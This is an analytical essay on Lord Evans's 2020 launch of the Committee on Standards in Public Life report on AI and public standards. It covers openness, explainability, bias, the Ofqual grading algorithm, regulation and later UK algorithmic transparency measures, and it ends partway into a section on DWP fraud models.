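# Lord Evans's remarks on AI and public standards, February 2020

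## The report and the statements with which Lord Evans presented it

On 10 February 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an independent body that advised the British Prime Minister on ethical standards, published its 21st report, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*. The Committee had spent most of a year examining whether public bodies could keep to their ethical code while using artificial intelligence (AI) for part of their decision-making. It focused mainly on machine learning, software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict, classify or recommend. The Committee's chair, Lord Evans of Weardale, presented the results in a foreword, a press statement, several articles and a radio interview. He argued that the public would trust government with AI only if government clearly kept to the code while introducing it. He also said that government was already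 failing on openness, one part of the code, because outsiders could hardly find out where it used AI.

### The Committee and its chair

John Major, then Prime Minister, set up the Committee in 1994. It held inquiries and published reports with recommendations, but it could not oblige ministers or anyone else to act on them, and it did not investigate individuals. The Ethics and Integrity Commission, which replaced it on 13 October 2025, has the same limits.

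Before becoming chair, Evans spent 33 years in MI5, the domestic security service, including six as its Director General, according to the notice of his appointment, *Prime Minister appoints Lord Evans of Weardale as Chair of the Committee*. He retired from MI5 in 2013 and entered the House of Lords the next year as a crossbencher, a member who belongs to no party. He became chair in October 2018, and his five-year term ended in October 2023, as Local Government Lawyer reported in *MPs give green light to next chair of Committee on Standards*.

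Before Evans took the post, the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee questioned him in a hearing published as *Oral evidence* (2018). The MP David Jones pointed out that the committee Evans was to chair had no direct levers, and asked how he would get its recommendations carried out. Evans said that its reports had to be persuasive and well researched, that publicity encouraged people to respond, and that the committee should go back and challenge those who had not followed its advice. He also told the MPs that "if Government needs to be criticised I am quite happy to criticise Government". Because the committee had no powers of its own, much of its influence depended on publicity such as the articles of February 2020.

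### The Seven Principles of Public Life

The ethical code dates from the Committee's first report, in 1995, under its first chair, Lord Nolan, and people usually call its seven parts the Nolan Principles. They apply to everyone in public office, from ministers and councillors to police officers and school staff, and to private companies that deliver public services. In substance they are:

- **Selflessness:** act solely in the public interest.
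- **Integrity:** avoid obligations to people who might try to exert improper influence, take no decision for private gain, and declare and resolve any interests.
- **Objectivity:** decide impartially, on merit and on the best evidence, without discrimination or bias.
- **Accountability:** answer to the public for decisions and submit to scrutiny.
- **Openness:** decide transparently, and withhold information only for clear and lawful reasons.
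- **Honesty:** be truthful.
- **Leadership:** live by the principles, promote them and challenge poor behaviour.

The Committee judged that AI put particular strain on openness, accountability and objectivity. Openness suffers when nobody publishes where the systems are in use. Accountability is at risk because an official who relies on a system may be unable to say who made a decision or why. People in the field call a system a "black box" if nobody can explain its decisions, and "explainable AI" if someone can. Data bias threatens objectivity because a system that learns from records that are prejudiced against some groups, or leave them out, can treat those groups unfairly in every case it handles.

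When the review began, it was an open question whether the principles needed rewriting. In June 2019 Evans told MLex, a news service that covers regulation, that they were "not holy writ" and might need new wording if AI radically changed the delivery of services (*UK's AI ethics review puts public procurement in the spotlight* (2019)). By February 2020 the Committee had concluded that they did not need rewriting. *Human ethical standards aren't adequate for artificial intelligence*, a reply in TheArticle to one of Evans's launch articles, disputed this. It argued that the principles presuppose a known person who acts with a known state of mind, while AI is attractive because it reaches decisions by routes that do not mirror human thought, so disclosure may be impossible even for a willing official. The Committee in effect answered this objection by recommending that public bodies allocate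 and document responsibility for every system, and that the people operating a system be able to exercise that responsibility meaningfully. This works only where someone can explain the system, so it depends heavily on whether the Committee was right to believe that explainable AI was a realistic goal for the public sector.

### How the Committee gathered its evidence

The Committee announced the review on 25 March 2019 in a press release, *AI and Public Standards*. The review aimed to find out whether existing rules were enough to maintain standards as the technology spread. In a blog post three days later, *Why CSPL are reviewing artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2019), Evans asked readers to write in if they had something to contribute. The Committee left out general worries about privacy because they fell outside its remit.

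The appendix on method in the Committee's report lists 50 meetings and calls with individual stakeholders. These stakeholders included Big Brother Watch, which campaigns for civil liberties, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Kent Police, Moorfields Eye Hospital and the Chief Rabbi. Officials, academics and suppliers attended three roundtables in London in May and June 2019. The Committee received 19 or 20 written submissions (the appendix gives both figures). The polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,016 adults in Great Britain and ran two focus groups, one with members of the public and one with front-line officials.

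There was no formal public consultation. Anyone could send in a submission until 12 July 2019, according to MLex, but all except one of the contributors on the Committee's list are listed with an organisation. The evidence is therefore strong on what specialists, regulators and suppliers thought, but it includes only one poll and one focus group on the views of ordinary citizens. This matters because the report is so concerned with public confidence.

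The Committee made 15 recommendations, eight of them to government, national bodies and regulators. It wanted government to explain how the three overlapping sets of ethical principles for AI then in circulation fitted together. It asked the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which oversees discrimination law, for guidance on how public bodies using AI should comply with that law. It called for mandatory, published assessments of each system's effect on public standards, and for guidelines on the disclosure of AI systems. It wanted existing regulators to adapt with help from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government's advisory body on data and AI, and did not want a new AI regulator.

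The remaining seven recommendations were for the organisations, public or private, that run services, and dealt with their internal management. These organisations were advised to assess risks at the design stage, draw on a diverse range of views, make clear who is responsible, monitor the system, let others scrutinise it, tell citizens how to appeal, and train staff.

The Committee recommended that government use its purchasing power by writing ethical requirements into tenders and contracts. Evans had raised the idea in the MLex interview of 28 June 2019, calling it a "thesis" that the Committee was still checking. Some companies had told the Committee that they could probably make their systems more explainable, but, in his paraphrase, "nobody's asked for it, so we haven't". Suppliers have an obvious reason to blame the customer, but evidence from the buyers' side supported their account.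 Sabine Gerdon of the government's Office for AI had told the May roundtable that ethical considerations formed no part of the mandatory process for assessing bids. Evans returned to the subject in a House of Lords debate in May 2022, *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate*, saying he was not sure that government was using its spending power as well as it should.

Evans began that speech of May 2022 by declaring that he advised Luminance Technologies and Darktrace, which both use AI. He appears to have held both roles in 2020 as well. MLex had described him as an adviser to both companies in June 2019, and The Canary's *Former head of MI5 to lead electoral review we need accountability* (October 2020) cited both roles from the register of interests. A representative told The Canary that Evans declared his interests openly and that members of the Committee managed conflicts as they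 arose. But that exchange concerned a review of election finance, and part of the defence was that none of the organisations he advised worked in politics or elections. The AI inquiry, which made a recommendation on how the state should buy AI, was closer to the companies' business. Neither company appears among those who met the Committee or wrote to it.

### What Evans wrote and said at the launch

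The foreword is a letter to Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, signed by Evans alone. It is the most diplomatic of the launch texts, and in it Evans did not accuse the government of failing at anything. He praised four public bodies by name for their work on AI, called the regulatory framework "a work in progress" with notable deficiencies, and asked for action on transparency and data bias.

FutureScot's *Public need greater reassurance about use of artificial intelligence in public sector* and Local Government Lawyer's *Standards watchdog calls for guidance on governance and coherent regulatory framework* both reproduced long passages from the press statement. In it, Evans stressed the need for reassurance. He said AI could bring huge benefits, but the public needed to know more about how the state used it.

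He was blunter in a post on the Committee's blog, *High standards can help unleash the potential of AI* (2020), which was for people who already followed its work. He argued there that dealing with the risks early was ethical and should also bring AI into use sooner. Evans (2020) also wrote for officials in the trade magazine Civil Service World. He presented the remedy as ordinary risk management, which the civil service already knew how to do, and called for "more proactive disclosure", meaning that public bodies should announce their systems without waiting to be asked.

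Evans also wrote two articles for a wider readership. The Times article is known through a news report, Global Government Forum's *UK standards committee* (2020), which quotes a passage that matches the blog word for word. The other, *Artificial Intelligence poses a challenge to our principles*, appeared on the comment website TheArticle. In it Evans wrote more about the citizen's position, noting that people often have no choice about whether a public body's algorithm decides their case, and called for a clear system of redress. He also gave an interview to *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4.

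The shift in tone is clearest in the texts' passages on openness. The last row is from the report's executive summary, which Evans did not sign as his own.

| Text | Readers | Verdict on openness | Finding out where AI is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreword | The Prime Minister | "urgent need" for guidance and regulation | not mentioned |
| Press statement | Journalists | "not sufficiently transparent" | "too difficult" |
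| Committee blog | Followers of its work | "government is failing" | "extremely difficult" |
| Civil Service World | Officials | "the government was failing" | "very difficult" |
| The Times | Newspaper readers | "failing" | "extremely difficult" |
| TheArticle | General readers | "government is currently failing" | "almost impossible" |
| Executive summary | All readers of the report | "the government is failing on openness" | "too difficult" |

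The blog and the two articles that survive in full share whole sentences, so they look like versions of a single draft. The differences between "very", "extremely" and "almost impossible" probably reflect editing for different readers rather than different findings. The absence of the word "failing" from Evans's press statement matters more. In the executive summary, the sentence containing that word comes immediately before one about insufficient transparency and the difficulty of finding out where machine learning is in use. The press statement repeats the second sentence word for word but omits the first, so a journalist who worked from the statement alone would not have seen the report's judgement of failure.

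This was hardly concealment, since the executive summary begins two pages after the foreword and the blog went up the same day. But it affects who can be quoted for what. The executive summary is the collective text of a committee that included Labour and Conservative MPs and a Liberal Democrat peer, so its verdict on openness carries their authority as well as the chair's. Evans makes the charge in his own name in the blog and the articles.

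The launch texts are harder to reconcile on the remedy. In the foreword, Evans asked for "enforceable regulation" on transparency and data bias. In the blog, he wrote that the Committee was not calling for a change in the law, because data-protection law already provided sufficient safeguards on explanations and the Equality Act 2010 provided a strong basis for preventing discrimination. The two positions are consistent on data bias, since the law exists and regulators need to explain how it applies to AI. They are less consistent on transparency, where the Committee recommended only that government "establish guidelines" on disclosure. Of the 15 recommendations, the mandatory, published impact assessment comes closest to a duty, but even there the Committee asked government to "consider" how to fit such a requirement into existing processes.

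## Why public confidence was said to depend on the Nolan Principles

Evans never set out in one place why public trust in AI should depend on the Nolan Principles, but the launch texts and the report together supply an argument in five steps:

1. AI will change how public bodies make decisions.
2. People will accept this only if they can see that public standards still hold.
3. AI puts openness, accountability and objectivity under strain.
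4. Existing law and ordinary risk management can protect all three.
5. High standards will therefore bring AI into use sooner.

The argument began with a forecast that public bodies would use more AI. The Committee on Standards in Public Life found that they were using little of it in 2019. Most of the projects it saw were in development or at the proof-of-concept stage, and many organisations were still working on basic digitisation. The forecast has held up. In January 2025 the government planned a unit "to build and deploy AI into public services", a phrase Lord Clement-Jones quoted in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

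The argument depends mostly on the second step, the link between standards and trust, which Evans described in two ways. In his launch post on the Committee's blog, he treated standards as necessary for people to trust government, though people might still withhold trust when standards are met. In the foreword he wrote that, given appropriate safeguards and regulations, "the public can have confidence" that new technologies will respect the principles. This is closer to a promise, and the last step depends on this stronger version because standards will speed up adoption only if people respond to them with trust.

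### What people told Deltapoll

Deltapoll carried out the Committee's survey between 14 and 17 June 2019. It described AI to respondents as software that finds patterns in millions of data points and draws conclusions from them, then asked about six uses. Among respondents, 64% were comfortable with AI that looked for fraud in immigration checks, and 53% each with AI that scanned CVs and AI that diagnosed cancer from medical scans. Fewer were comfortable with AI that predicted which petty criminals would turn to serious gun or knife crime (40%), drew up a care plan for a seven-year-old with special educational needs (34%), or judged whether to release a prisoner (22%).

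Respondents seem to have judged these systems by their purpose, and perhaps by their own chances of being subject to them, since most would never face an immigration check in Britain. Their answers do not match how easy the systems are to explain. Software that reads cancer scans is among the hardest to explain, while a prediction of reoffending can rest on a few facts about the prisoner.

Deltapoll then asked how confident people were that government and the public sector would use AI ethically. Only 31% were confident and 53% were not. The question came straight after the six scenarios, so respondents had some hard cases in mind. Finally, Deltapoll asked what would make them more comfortable:

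| Safeguard | More comfortable | No difference | Less comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human always has the final say | 69% | 18% | 4% |
| A right of appeal to a human specialist | 66% | 20% | 5% |
| A known accuracy of 95% | 54% | 28% | 7% |
| An easy explanation of the decision | 51% | 33% | 3% |
| A clear understanding of how the AI works | 51% | 30% | 4% |
| Approval by a government ethics regulator | 36% | 42% | 11% |

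The bottom row raises a problem for the foreword. The largest group of respondents said a regulator's approval would make no difference to them, and it put off more people than any other safeguard. People who doubt the government may also doubt a regulator that belongs to it. The figure is evidence against the idea that regulation reassures people simply by existing, though it doesn't measure support for Evans's plan, which did not include such a body. Respondents mostly wanted a person who could overrule the machine in their own case. The law can guarantee that, and the Committee recommended that providers always tell citizens how to appeal. Regulation would probably win confidence much more through what it secured for individuals than through official approval.

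Deltapoll asked no questions about openness, such as whether people would feel better if public bodies announced which systems they used. People in the focus groups preferred openness but thought too much information was as unhelpful as too little. When Evans told civil servants that transparency was "a critical first step" towards public trust, he was therefore relying on argument and on what experts had told the Committee.

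### Openness and the exam grades of 2020

In the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill had argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that greater transparency can fail to produce trust or even reduce it. Six months after the Committee reported, England's exam grades became a difficult test of the link between openness and trust.

The pandemic had closed the schools, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, used a statistical model to adjust the grades teachers proposed. *Can algorithms ever make the grade?* (Jones and Safak, 2020) describes how Ofqual took the spread of grades each school had achieved in the past and fitted the current pupils to it, in the order their teachers had ranked them. A strong pupil at a school with weak past results could be given a lower grade however good their own work was. Classes too small for the method kept their teachers'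 grades, which favoured private schools because their classes tend to be smaller. The model lowered about two in five results, according to *Was 2020 a watershed for public sector use of algorithms?* (Trendall, 2021). After days of protest, the authorities used teachers' assessments instead.

Ofqual published a good deal about the model, but late. It held a consultation in April and announced in June that it would standardise grades. It gave more detail only after schools had submitted their grades and rankings, and it withheld the exact model until results day. The Science Media Centre reported that by then the published method was detailed enough for one outside expert to build an interactive visualisation of how the algorithm calculated grades. Schools had less information about their own results. Sherwood's *Why ‘exams as usual’ are a bad idea* attributes this to the exam boards' instructions,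 which did not require the boards to give schools details of a national correction to the grades. The Royal Statistical Society had offered independent experts to advise on the model, but Ofqual wanted them to sign a five-year non-disclosure agreement.

Observers drew lessons that are more compatible than they seem. Jones and Safak wrote that telling students an algorithm had settled their grades did nothing to resolve the anger. The MPs on the Education Committee blamed a lack of transparency and independence at Ofqual, which meant that people missed chances to warn of problems. Publishing the model earlier would have let statisticians and MPs criticise it while Ofqual could still change it. But it would have done little to make pupils trust the model, because the better they understood it, the more clearly they would have seen that their grades depended on the results of former pupils.

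*Securing public confidence in algorithms*, by the Office for Statistics Regulation, reviewed the grading models of all four UK nations and found that none had commanded public confidence. Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute told Trendall that in Northern Ireland, a gap of two grades or more between the model and the teacher automatically led to a human review. This was a form of the safeguard that Deltapoll's respondents liked best, but it did not win public confidence in the grades. A legal duty did not secure that confidence either. Ofqual told MPs that its founding statute required the award of grades to "command public confidence".

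In *Decision-making by algorithm must meet Nolan's tests*, a post on the Committee's blog dated 19 August 2020, Evans called the Ofqual affair "a high stakes example" of the problems the Committee had anticipated. He asked whether the algorithm was to blame or whether the trouble was really about openness, accountability and objectivity. He wrote that accountability "cannot be outsourced to an algorithm" and had to rest with the leaders who chose to use one. He did not discuss how much Ofqual had published about the algorithm, or whether publishing it sooner would have helped.

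The principle of objectivity gives Evans a good reply to anyone who cites the exam grades against him, since a grade that depends on a school's past is hardly a decision on merit. But the seven principles are so broad that a defender of his argument can find a breach in almost any system the public rejects, which makes the claim that trust depends on them very hard to disprove. The exam case is consistent with the blog's claim that people will not trust government without high standards, but it fits much less well with the foreword's suggestion that safeguards bring confidence.

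### Whether explainable AI was a realistic goal

In his press statement, as reproduced by Local Government Lawyer, Evans called explainable AI "a realistic and attainable goal" for the public sector, provided that public bodies and companies prioritised public standards when designing their systems.

The Committee's case for this was mostly about simple models. Contributors expected most public-sector systems to work on plain records such as demographic data. Reuben Binns, a research fellow at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, told the Committee that a simpler model would lose little accuracy and let officials see which variables mattered. The Committee also heard that public bodies were unlikely to use neural networks in the near future. These networks pass data through many layers of calculation that people find hard to follow.

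The claim about simple models was doubtful even in February 2020. Elsewhere in the report, the Committee named health care and policing as the fields with the most developed AI programmes. It mentioned live facial recognition, which police forces were already using, and software that identified eye disease. Software that recognises images generally relies on neural networks, so the claim suited a benefits office better than a hospital or a police force.

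Large language models then made the forecast out of date. In May 2023 Evans wrote on the Committee's blog, in *AI brings potentially huge benefits to the public sector*, that ChatGPT and other tools were starting to transform how people deal with organisations, including public ones. In its 2024 follow-up, the Committee noted that the public sector might already be using such models and that the government had issued guidance on generative AI. In 2025 the UK government published an *AI Playbook* to help public bodies use a wider range of AI technologies. A language model, which is a very large neural network, can produce reasons for an answer on request, but those reasons need not match the calculation behind the answer, so a citizen may learn little from them about why a case went the way it did.

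A narrower goal is still achievable, because an official who really made a decision can explain it even if software helped. The Committee had also put the burden of proof on officials to justify withholding an explanation. But human involvement could become a formality. The Committee's *AI Seminar Summary Note* (2024) reports that participants discussed the risk of "sleepwalking" into a world where machines effectively make the decisions. Officials could then explain only that they had signed off a decision.

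### Data bias

Evans's warning about data bias has held up better. He wrote in the blog that technical "solutions" did not yet exist. In the report, which is slightly less bleak, data scientists described ways to reduce bias but doubted that any system could be entirely free of it. Removing ethnicity from the data achieves little if a person's location is a proxy for it. Removing sex from a model of reoffending would probably make it harsher on women, who reoffend less often than men. The Committee therefore wanted public bodies to know how their systems were biased and whom that bias harmed. It also reported that machine learning could expose prejudice in decisions humans were already making.

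Evans was less convincing when he called the Equality Act 2010 a strong legal foundation against discrimination by algorithm. The Act protects nine characteristics, including race, sex and disability, but not social class. Trendall reported that the exam model did most harm to high-performing pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds. The CDEI had pointed out in 2019 that an algorithm could be unfair to people because of their socio-economic background without involving a legally protected characteristic, and the Committee quoted the passage.

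### Regulators, the law and the fate of the CDEI

Evans opposed a new AI regulator, although the Committee had heard a serious case for one. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court justice, wanted an independent body of technical experts, lawyers and ethicists to oversee algorithms, partly because government lacked the technical capacity to do it well. Most contributors thought a single regulator impractical because the risks differ between fields and existing regulators would have to deal with AI in their own fields anyway.

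Evans later made this conclusion sound more tentative. In his post of May 2023 he wrote that the weight of evidence "at that time" had been against a specific AI regulator. In August the Committee said in its *Submission to Lords Communications and Digital Committee Inquiry on Large Language Models* (2023) that further work might lead it to modify its recommendations. It had just written to 49 regulators to ask how they were adapting to AI. Only 25 replied. All but three of those said they had made changes, though some said that tight budgets limited what they could do.

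The foreword's call for "enforceable regulation" is mostly compatible with the blog's statement that the Committee sought no change in the law, because the Committee used "regulation" broadly. It counted procurement rules as a soft form of regulation, and it relied on the ICO, which can fine organisations and whose guidance the courts must consider. Even a mandatory impact assessment did not require an Act of Parliament, since Canada had introduced one after a Treasury directive. But the Committee also wanted legislation to put the CDEI on a statutory footing, and it asked government to stay open to revising discrimination law in the long term. The blog's statement was therefore accurate only for existing data protection and equality rules, and only for the time being.

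The exam grades also tested Evans's confidence in data-protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that seriously affect people and are based "solely" on automated processing. Lawyers had warned the Committee that a token human check might be enough to avoid the rule. The Committee was satisfied that ICO guidance closed this loophole by requiring meaningful human involvement. In August 2020 Ofqual maintained that its process was not automated because humans reviewed it, and the ICO accepted this. Binns, whose advice on simple models the Committee had quoted, called that interpretation "absurd". Norway's data-protection authority was stricter with the International Baccalaureate, whose model also used schools' past results, and gave notice that it intended to order the organisation to correct the grades. Without a change in the law, citizens'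 protection depended heavily on how a regulator interpreted it. Jones and Safak, who describe both cases, concluded that regulators' role needed to be defined where guidance was unclear.

The CDEI was supposed to give regulators expert help. In March 2020 Dame Shirley Pearce, a member of the Committee, wrote on its blog in *AI in the UK* (2020) that she still hoped for quick progress towards putting the CDEI on a statutory footing. The exam affair was awkward for the plan because Roger Taylor chaired both the CDEI and Ofqual. Taylor said afterwards that the "fundamental mistake" was to believe that the public would ever accept the grades. By May 2021 the government had only got as far as consulting on statutory status, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life’s 2020 Report* (2021).

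The CDEI never became an independent statutory body. In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and described its main role as developing tools and techniques for the responsible adoption of AI. The unit announced its break-up in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Its staff moved to three other parts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its work on public-sector AI went to the Government Digital Service. In July 2026 the government decided to share out the department's functions as well (*Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, 2026).

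### Whether high standards speed adoption

Evans claimed in the blog that early attention to ethics "should accelerate, rather than delay" adoption, whereas the Committee said only that clear standards "may" do so. The Committee's evidence came from contributors who said that organisations lacked the confidence to use AI without a clear framework. Policy experts also blamed a shortage of clean, good-quality data, which an ethical code would not fix. The Committee's own comparison of medicine with policing is even harder to reconcile with Evans's claim. Medicine had an established system for testing new technology and policing did not, yet these two fields had the most developed AI programmes, so weak standards had not held the police back.

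There is better evidence that a loss of confidence can stop a system already in use. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The Home Office had suspended an algorithm for sorting visa applications in August 2020, after campaigners challenged it in court as discriminatory. Trendall reported both cases, which support a more cautious form of Evans's argument. High standards may slow a system's introduction while officials consult and test, but they make it less likely that a public body will have to abandon the system later.

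## The charge that government was failing on openness

Evans told the *Today* programme that it was "very difficult to find out what algorithms are being used and where", and called this "a significant failing". According to Computer Weekly's *AI in public service must be accountable*, he also said that government had a duty to tell worried people if a public service was using AI on their information. He accepted that they could already make a Freedom of Information request, which obliges a public body to release information unless an exemption applies. But he wanted "a proactive declaration by any agency using AI", so that people could find out quickly and easily.

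Evans did not accuse anyone of secrecy, or use the word in his foreword, his blog post, his article for Civil Service World or the parts of the interview that Computer Weekly quoted. The closest the Committee's report comes is a quotation from the Law Society, which represents solicitors, about systems "developed in secretive circumstances". A government can fail on openness without being secretive, by never making a list of its systems rather than hiding one. FOI requests can help only if a list exists, because they cover only information that a public body has already recorded.

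### The evidence for the charge

The Committee on Standards in Public Life based the charge mostly on the accounts of people who had tried and failed to find out where government used AI. The government published no central audit of its use. The CDEI told the Committee it was "not aware of any body with systematic knowledge" of where the public sector used automated decision-making tools. Staff at the CDEI and at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, were frustrated that they could not find out which departments had such systems or how they used them. This is the strongest part of the evidence, because both organisations were helping government develop its AI policy and had little reason to embarrass it.

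Most of what the public knew came from journalists and academics, who relied on freedom of information requests, parliamentary questions and badly formatted procurement data. Crofton Black of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit news organisation, investigated government data systems this way in 2019. He wrote that people could tell the technology mattered but were "baffled as to what exactly is going on and who is doing it". Even when procurement data is well formatted, it is a poor substitute for disclosure, because a contract notice may give the supplier and the price without explaining what the software does, and a system that officials build themselves may involve no contract at all.

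Private suppliers made the problem worse by citing commercial confidentiality. The right to request information does not extend to private companies that provide public services, and in 2018 the Committee had asked the government to consult on changing this. Public bodies already had a duty under the Freedom of Information Act to publish some information without waiting for a request. But the ICO, which enforces the Act, told the Committee that this duty was of limited use for enforcing transparency because it was hard to assess how well they complied.

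The Committee was most concerned about policing and criminal justice. Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, described "a serious lack of transparency" about the technologies police forces were already using. Jamie Grace, a law lecturer at Sheffield Hallam University, gave an example in the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards Written Evidence*. Kent Police was testing EBIT, a tool that recommended whether officers should investigate a reported crime or shelve it. When Grace looked in 2018, the force's website had no clear information about EBIT, so victims could not easily learn what part it had played in their case. The Committee praised only two projects for transparency, and one of them was also in policing. An ethics committee advising on data projects at West Midlands Police published its minutes in full, including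 its criticisms of the police.

### Secrecy or missing records

Most of this evidence suggests that nobody had compiled the information. If officials had been hiding a list of systems from the public, the CDEI would probably have known about it. Each department presumably knew about most of its own systems, but nobody had the job of combining that information. Even a single department could lack a complete list. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the benefits system, was still developing a "live list" of its AI systems when it replied to the Committee's follow-up survey in 2023.

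Some of the withholding was also deliberate. Companies cited confidentiality, and people working on public-sector AI said that sensational press coverage often made public bodies wary of transparency. No law or institution specifically required these bodies to disclose their AI systems, and policy experts said that the biggest incentive to do so was often staff members' personal ethical commitment. Evans was right to choose the milder word, since this was reluctance rather than a policy of concealment.

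The lack of records also casts doubt on the Committee's finding that adoption of AI in the public sector "remains limited". If the CDEI could not find out where government was using AI, it is hard to see how the Committee could know that there was little of it. The Committee relied on the examples it saw, which came largely from organisations willing to talk to a standards watchdog. A public body quietly using a contested system was less likely to be among them. The Committee also cited a report in *The Guardian* that a third of councils used algorithmic systems to make welfare decisions, though some of these may have been too simple to count as machine learning. Even if adoption was limited, that would not help the government's case much, because a small number of systems would have been easy to list.

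### Recommendation 8 and its limits

The Committee's main remedy, in Recommendation 8, was to ask government for disclosure guidelines. These would specify which features of a system required transparency, such as the use of personal data to make predictions, and how public bodies should publish the information. At a minimum, the Committee wanted the public to know what a system was for, how officials used it and how it affected people's lives. It did not expect public bodies to publish every detail, and it thought that releasing the source code might be unnecessary or even undesirable. This was sensible, because few people can learn much from code, whereas someone who knows that a system was used in deciding their case can ask for an explanation or appeal.

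Evans had called on the radio for a declaration by "any agency", which sounds like a universal duty. Recommendation 8 was weaker because it proposed guidelines, which are only advice. In his blog post Evans said the Committee was adding its voice to those of the Law Society and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. But the Law Society wanted a national register of algorithms in criminal justice, and the Committee decided against recommending any central register. It feared that a register would be an overwhelming bureaucratic task and that the public would struggle to use it, as with the existing registers of procurement data. It also expected people to look for information on the website of the body concerned.

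The Committee was undecided about this. In the same part of the report, it said that the Law Society's register could be extended beyond criminal justice if there were a sensible threshold for inclusion, and it noted that the CDEI was interested in overseeing one. Notices on separate websites help people who already know which public body to check, but are much less useful to someone like Black who wants to know where AI is in use across government. The Committee had based its charge on the difficulty of getting that government-wide information.

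### The visa-screening tool

The Home Office's visa tool is a good test of what a declaration could have achieved. The tool rated each application red, amber or green for risk, based partly on the applicant's nationality. Officials still made the final decisions, but they gave red applications more scrutiny and refused far more of them.

The public learned about the tool gradually, mostly from sources outside the Home Office. The borders inspectorate described it in a 2017 report, and the *Financial Times* covered it in 2019. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, then challenged it in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal campaign group. The campaigners said the Home Office kept a secret list of suspect nationalities, and the department would not tell them which countries were on it. It suspended the tool in August 2020, before the court could rule, without accepting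 the allegations.

The kind of declaration the Committee wanted would have told applicants that software sorted them by risk, that an official made the decision and that a red rating meant closer scrutiny. To describe honestly how the tool affected people, the declaration would also have had to mention nationality. It probably would not have included the list of countries, because the Home Office could have argued that publishing it would help people evade checks. But the use of nationality was the main ground for the legal challenge, so a declaration could have brought that challenge forward by several years.

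The tool appears to have been a fairly simple scoring system, so a department told to declare its "AI" might reasonably have left it out. But Evans's phrase on *Today*, "what algorithms are being used", would have covered it.

### The government's response and the transparency standard

A minister replied in the Lords two days after the launch, but the government took 15 months to respond formally. In May 2021 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport neither accepted nor rejected the charge of failure. In answer to Recommendation 8, it said it was working with the CDEI to develop and pilot "algorithmic transparency measures", which followed from a commitment it had made in September 2020. It gave much the same answer to a recommendation that public bodies publish a statement on how their use of AI complied with the law. Both answers referred to the UK's "long-standing leadership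 in the field of transparency and openness", which is hard to reconcile with what the CDEI had told the Committee.

The pilot led to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which the government published in November 2021. It is a template on which public bodies record how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The government publishes the completed records online in one place, which is in effect the central register that the Committee had declined to recommend. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, whether or not they use AI.

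Evans said little about disclosure while the standard was voluntary. In May 2022, in the Lords debate *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)*, he praised GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, for publishing its ethical framework for AI, and noted that a generation earlier this part of government would have stayed hidden from the public. He did not repeat the charge of failure or mention the ATRS. A year later he recalled the Committee's finding on transparency in a blog post, as reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Standards watchdog acknowledges "potentially huge benefits" of AI to public sector*. He wrote two letters on 11 July 2023. In *Lord Evans to Minister for AI* (2023), he asked Viscount Camrose about progress on all eight recommendations to government, but singled out regulation and the future of the CDEI. In *Lord Evans to PM Adviser on AI* (2023), he asked Henry de Zoete for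 a meeting.

The Committee on Standards in Public Life published the results of this follow-up in 2024, after Evans had left. It reported the ATRS as the government's answer to Recommendation 8 but did not assess whether it was good enough. The Committee had also written to 31 public bodies, but only 13 replied, and the Home Office was not among them. Kent Police said that it had not yet implemented AI but was developing a model to help decide which crimes were most likely to be solvable, which sounds very much like the purpose of EBIT. The force may have abandoned EBIT by then or never counted it as AI.

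A voluntary standard produced very little disclosure. In May 2025 Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) put the total at 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, which leaves about six from the first two and a half years. The increase came after February 2024, when the government announced that the standard would become mandatory for central departments. The government set out the detailed rules that December in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). Departments did not comply at once. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for getting them to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records".

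By April 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The article dates the requirement to 2025 rather than 2024, perhaps because most departments began to comply then. Tesseract Academy's undated *Algorithmic transparency corpus* has 136 records from 73 public bodies. Given how few records there are, the Committee seems to have overestimated the bureaucratic burden of a register, although a complete one would be larger.

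The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that by December 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March that year, and that this gives "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. The picture is incomplete, because the exercise left out the many public bodies that work at arm's length from departments, as well as any tools that departments had missed or adopted after March. The requirement to publish also applies only to central government, and the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* merely encourages the wider public sector to publish records. Police forces therefore have no duty to use the standard, although the Committee had found the lack of transparency most pressing in policing.

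### The dispute over the DWP's fraud models

Since 2022 the DWP has used machine learning to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent or mistaken, so that staff can investigate. Campaigners have been trying to find out how these models work. The dispute here is mostly about the department withholding documents, because it has often had the ones they wanted.

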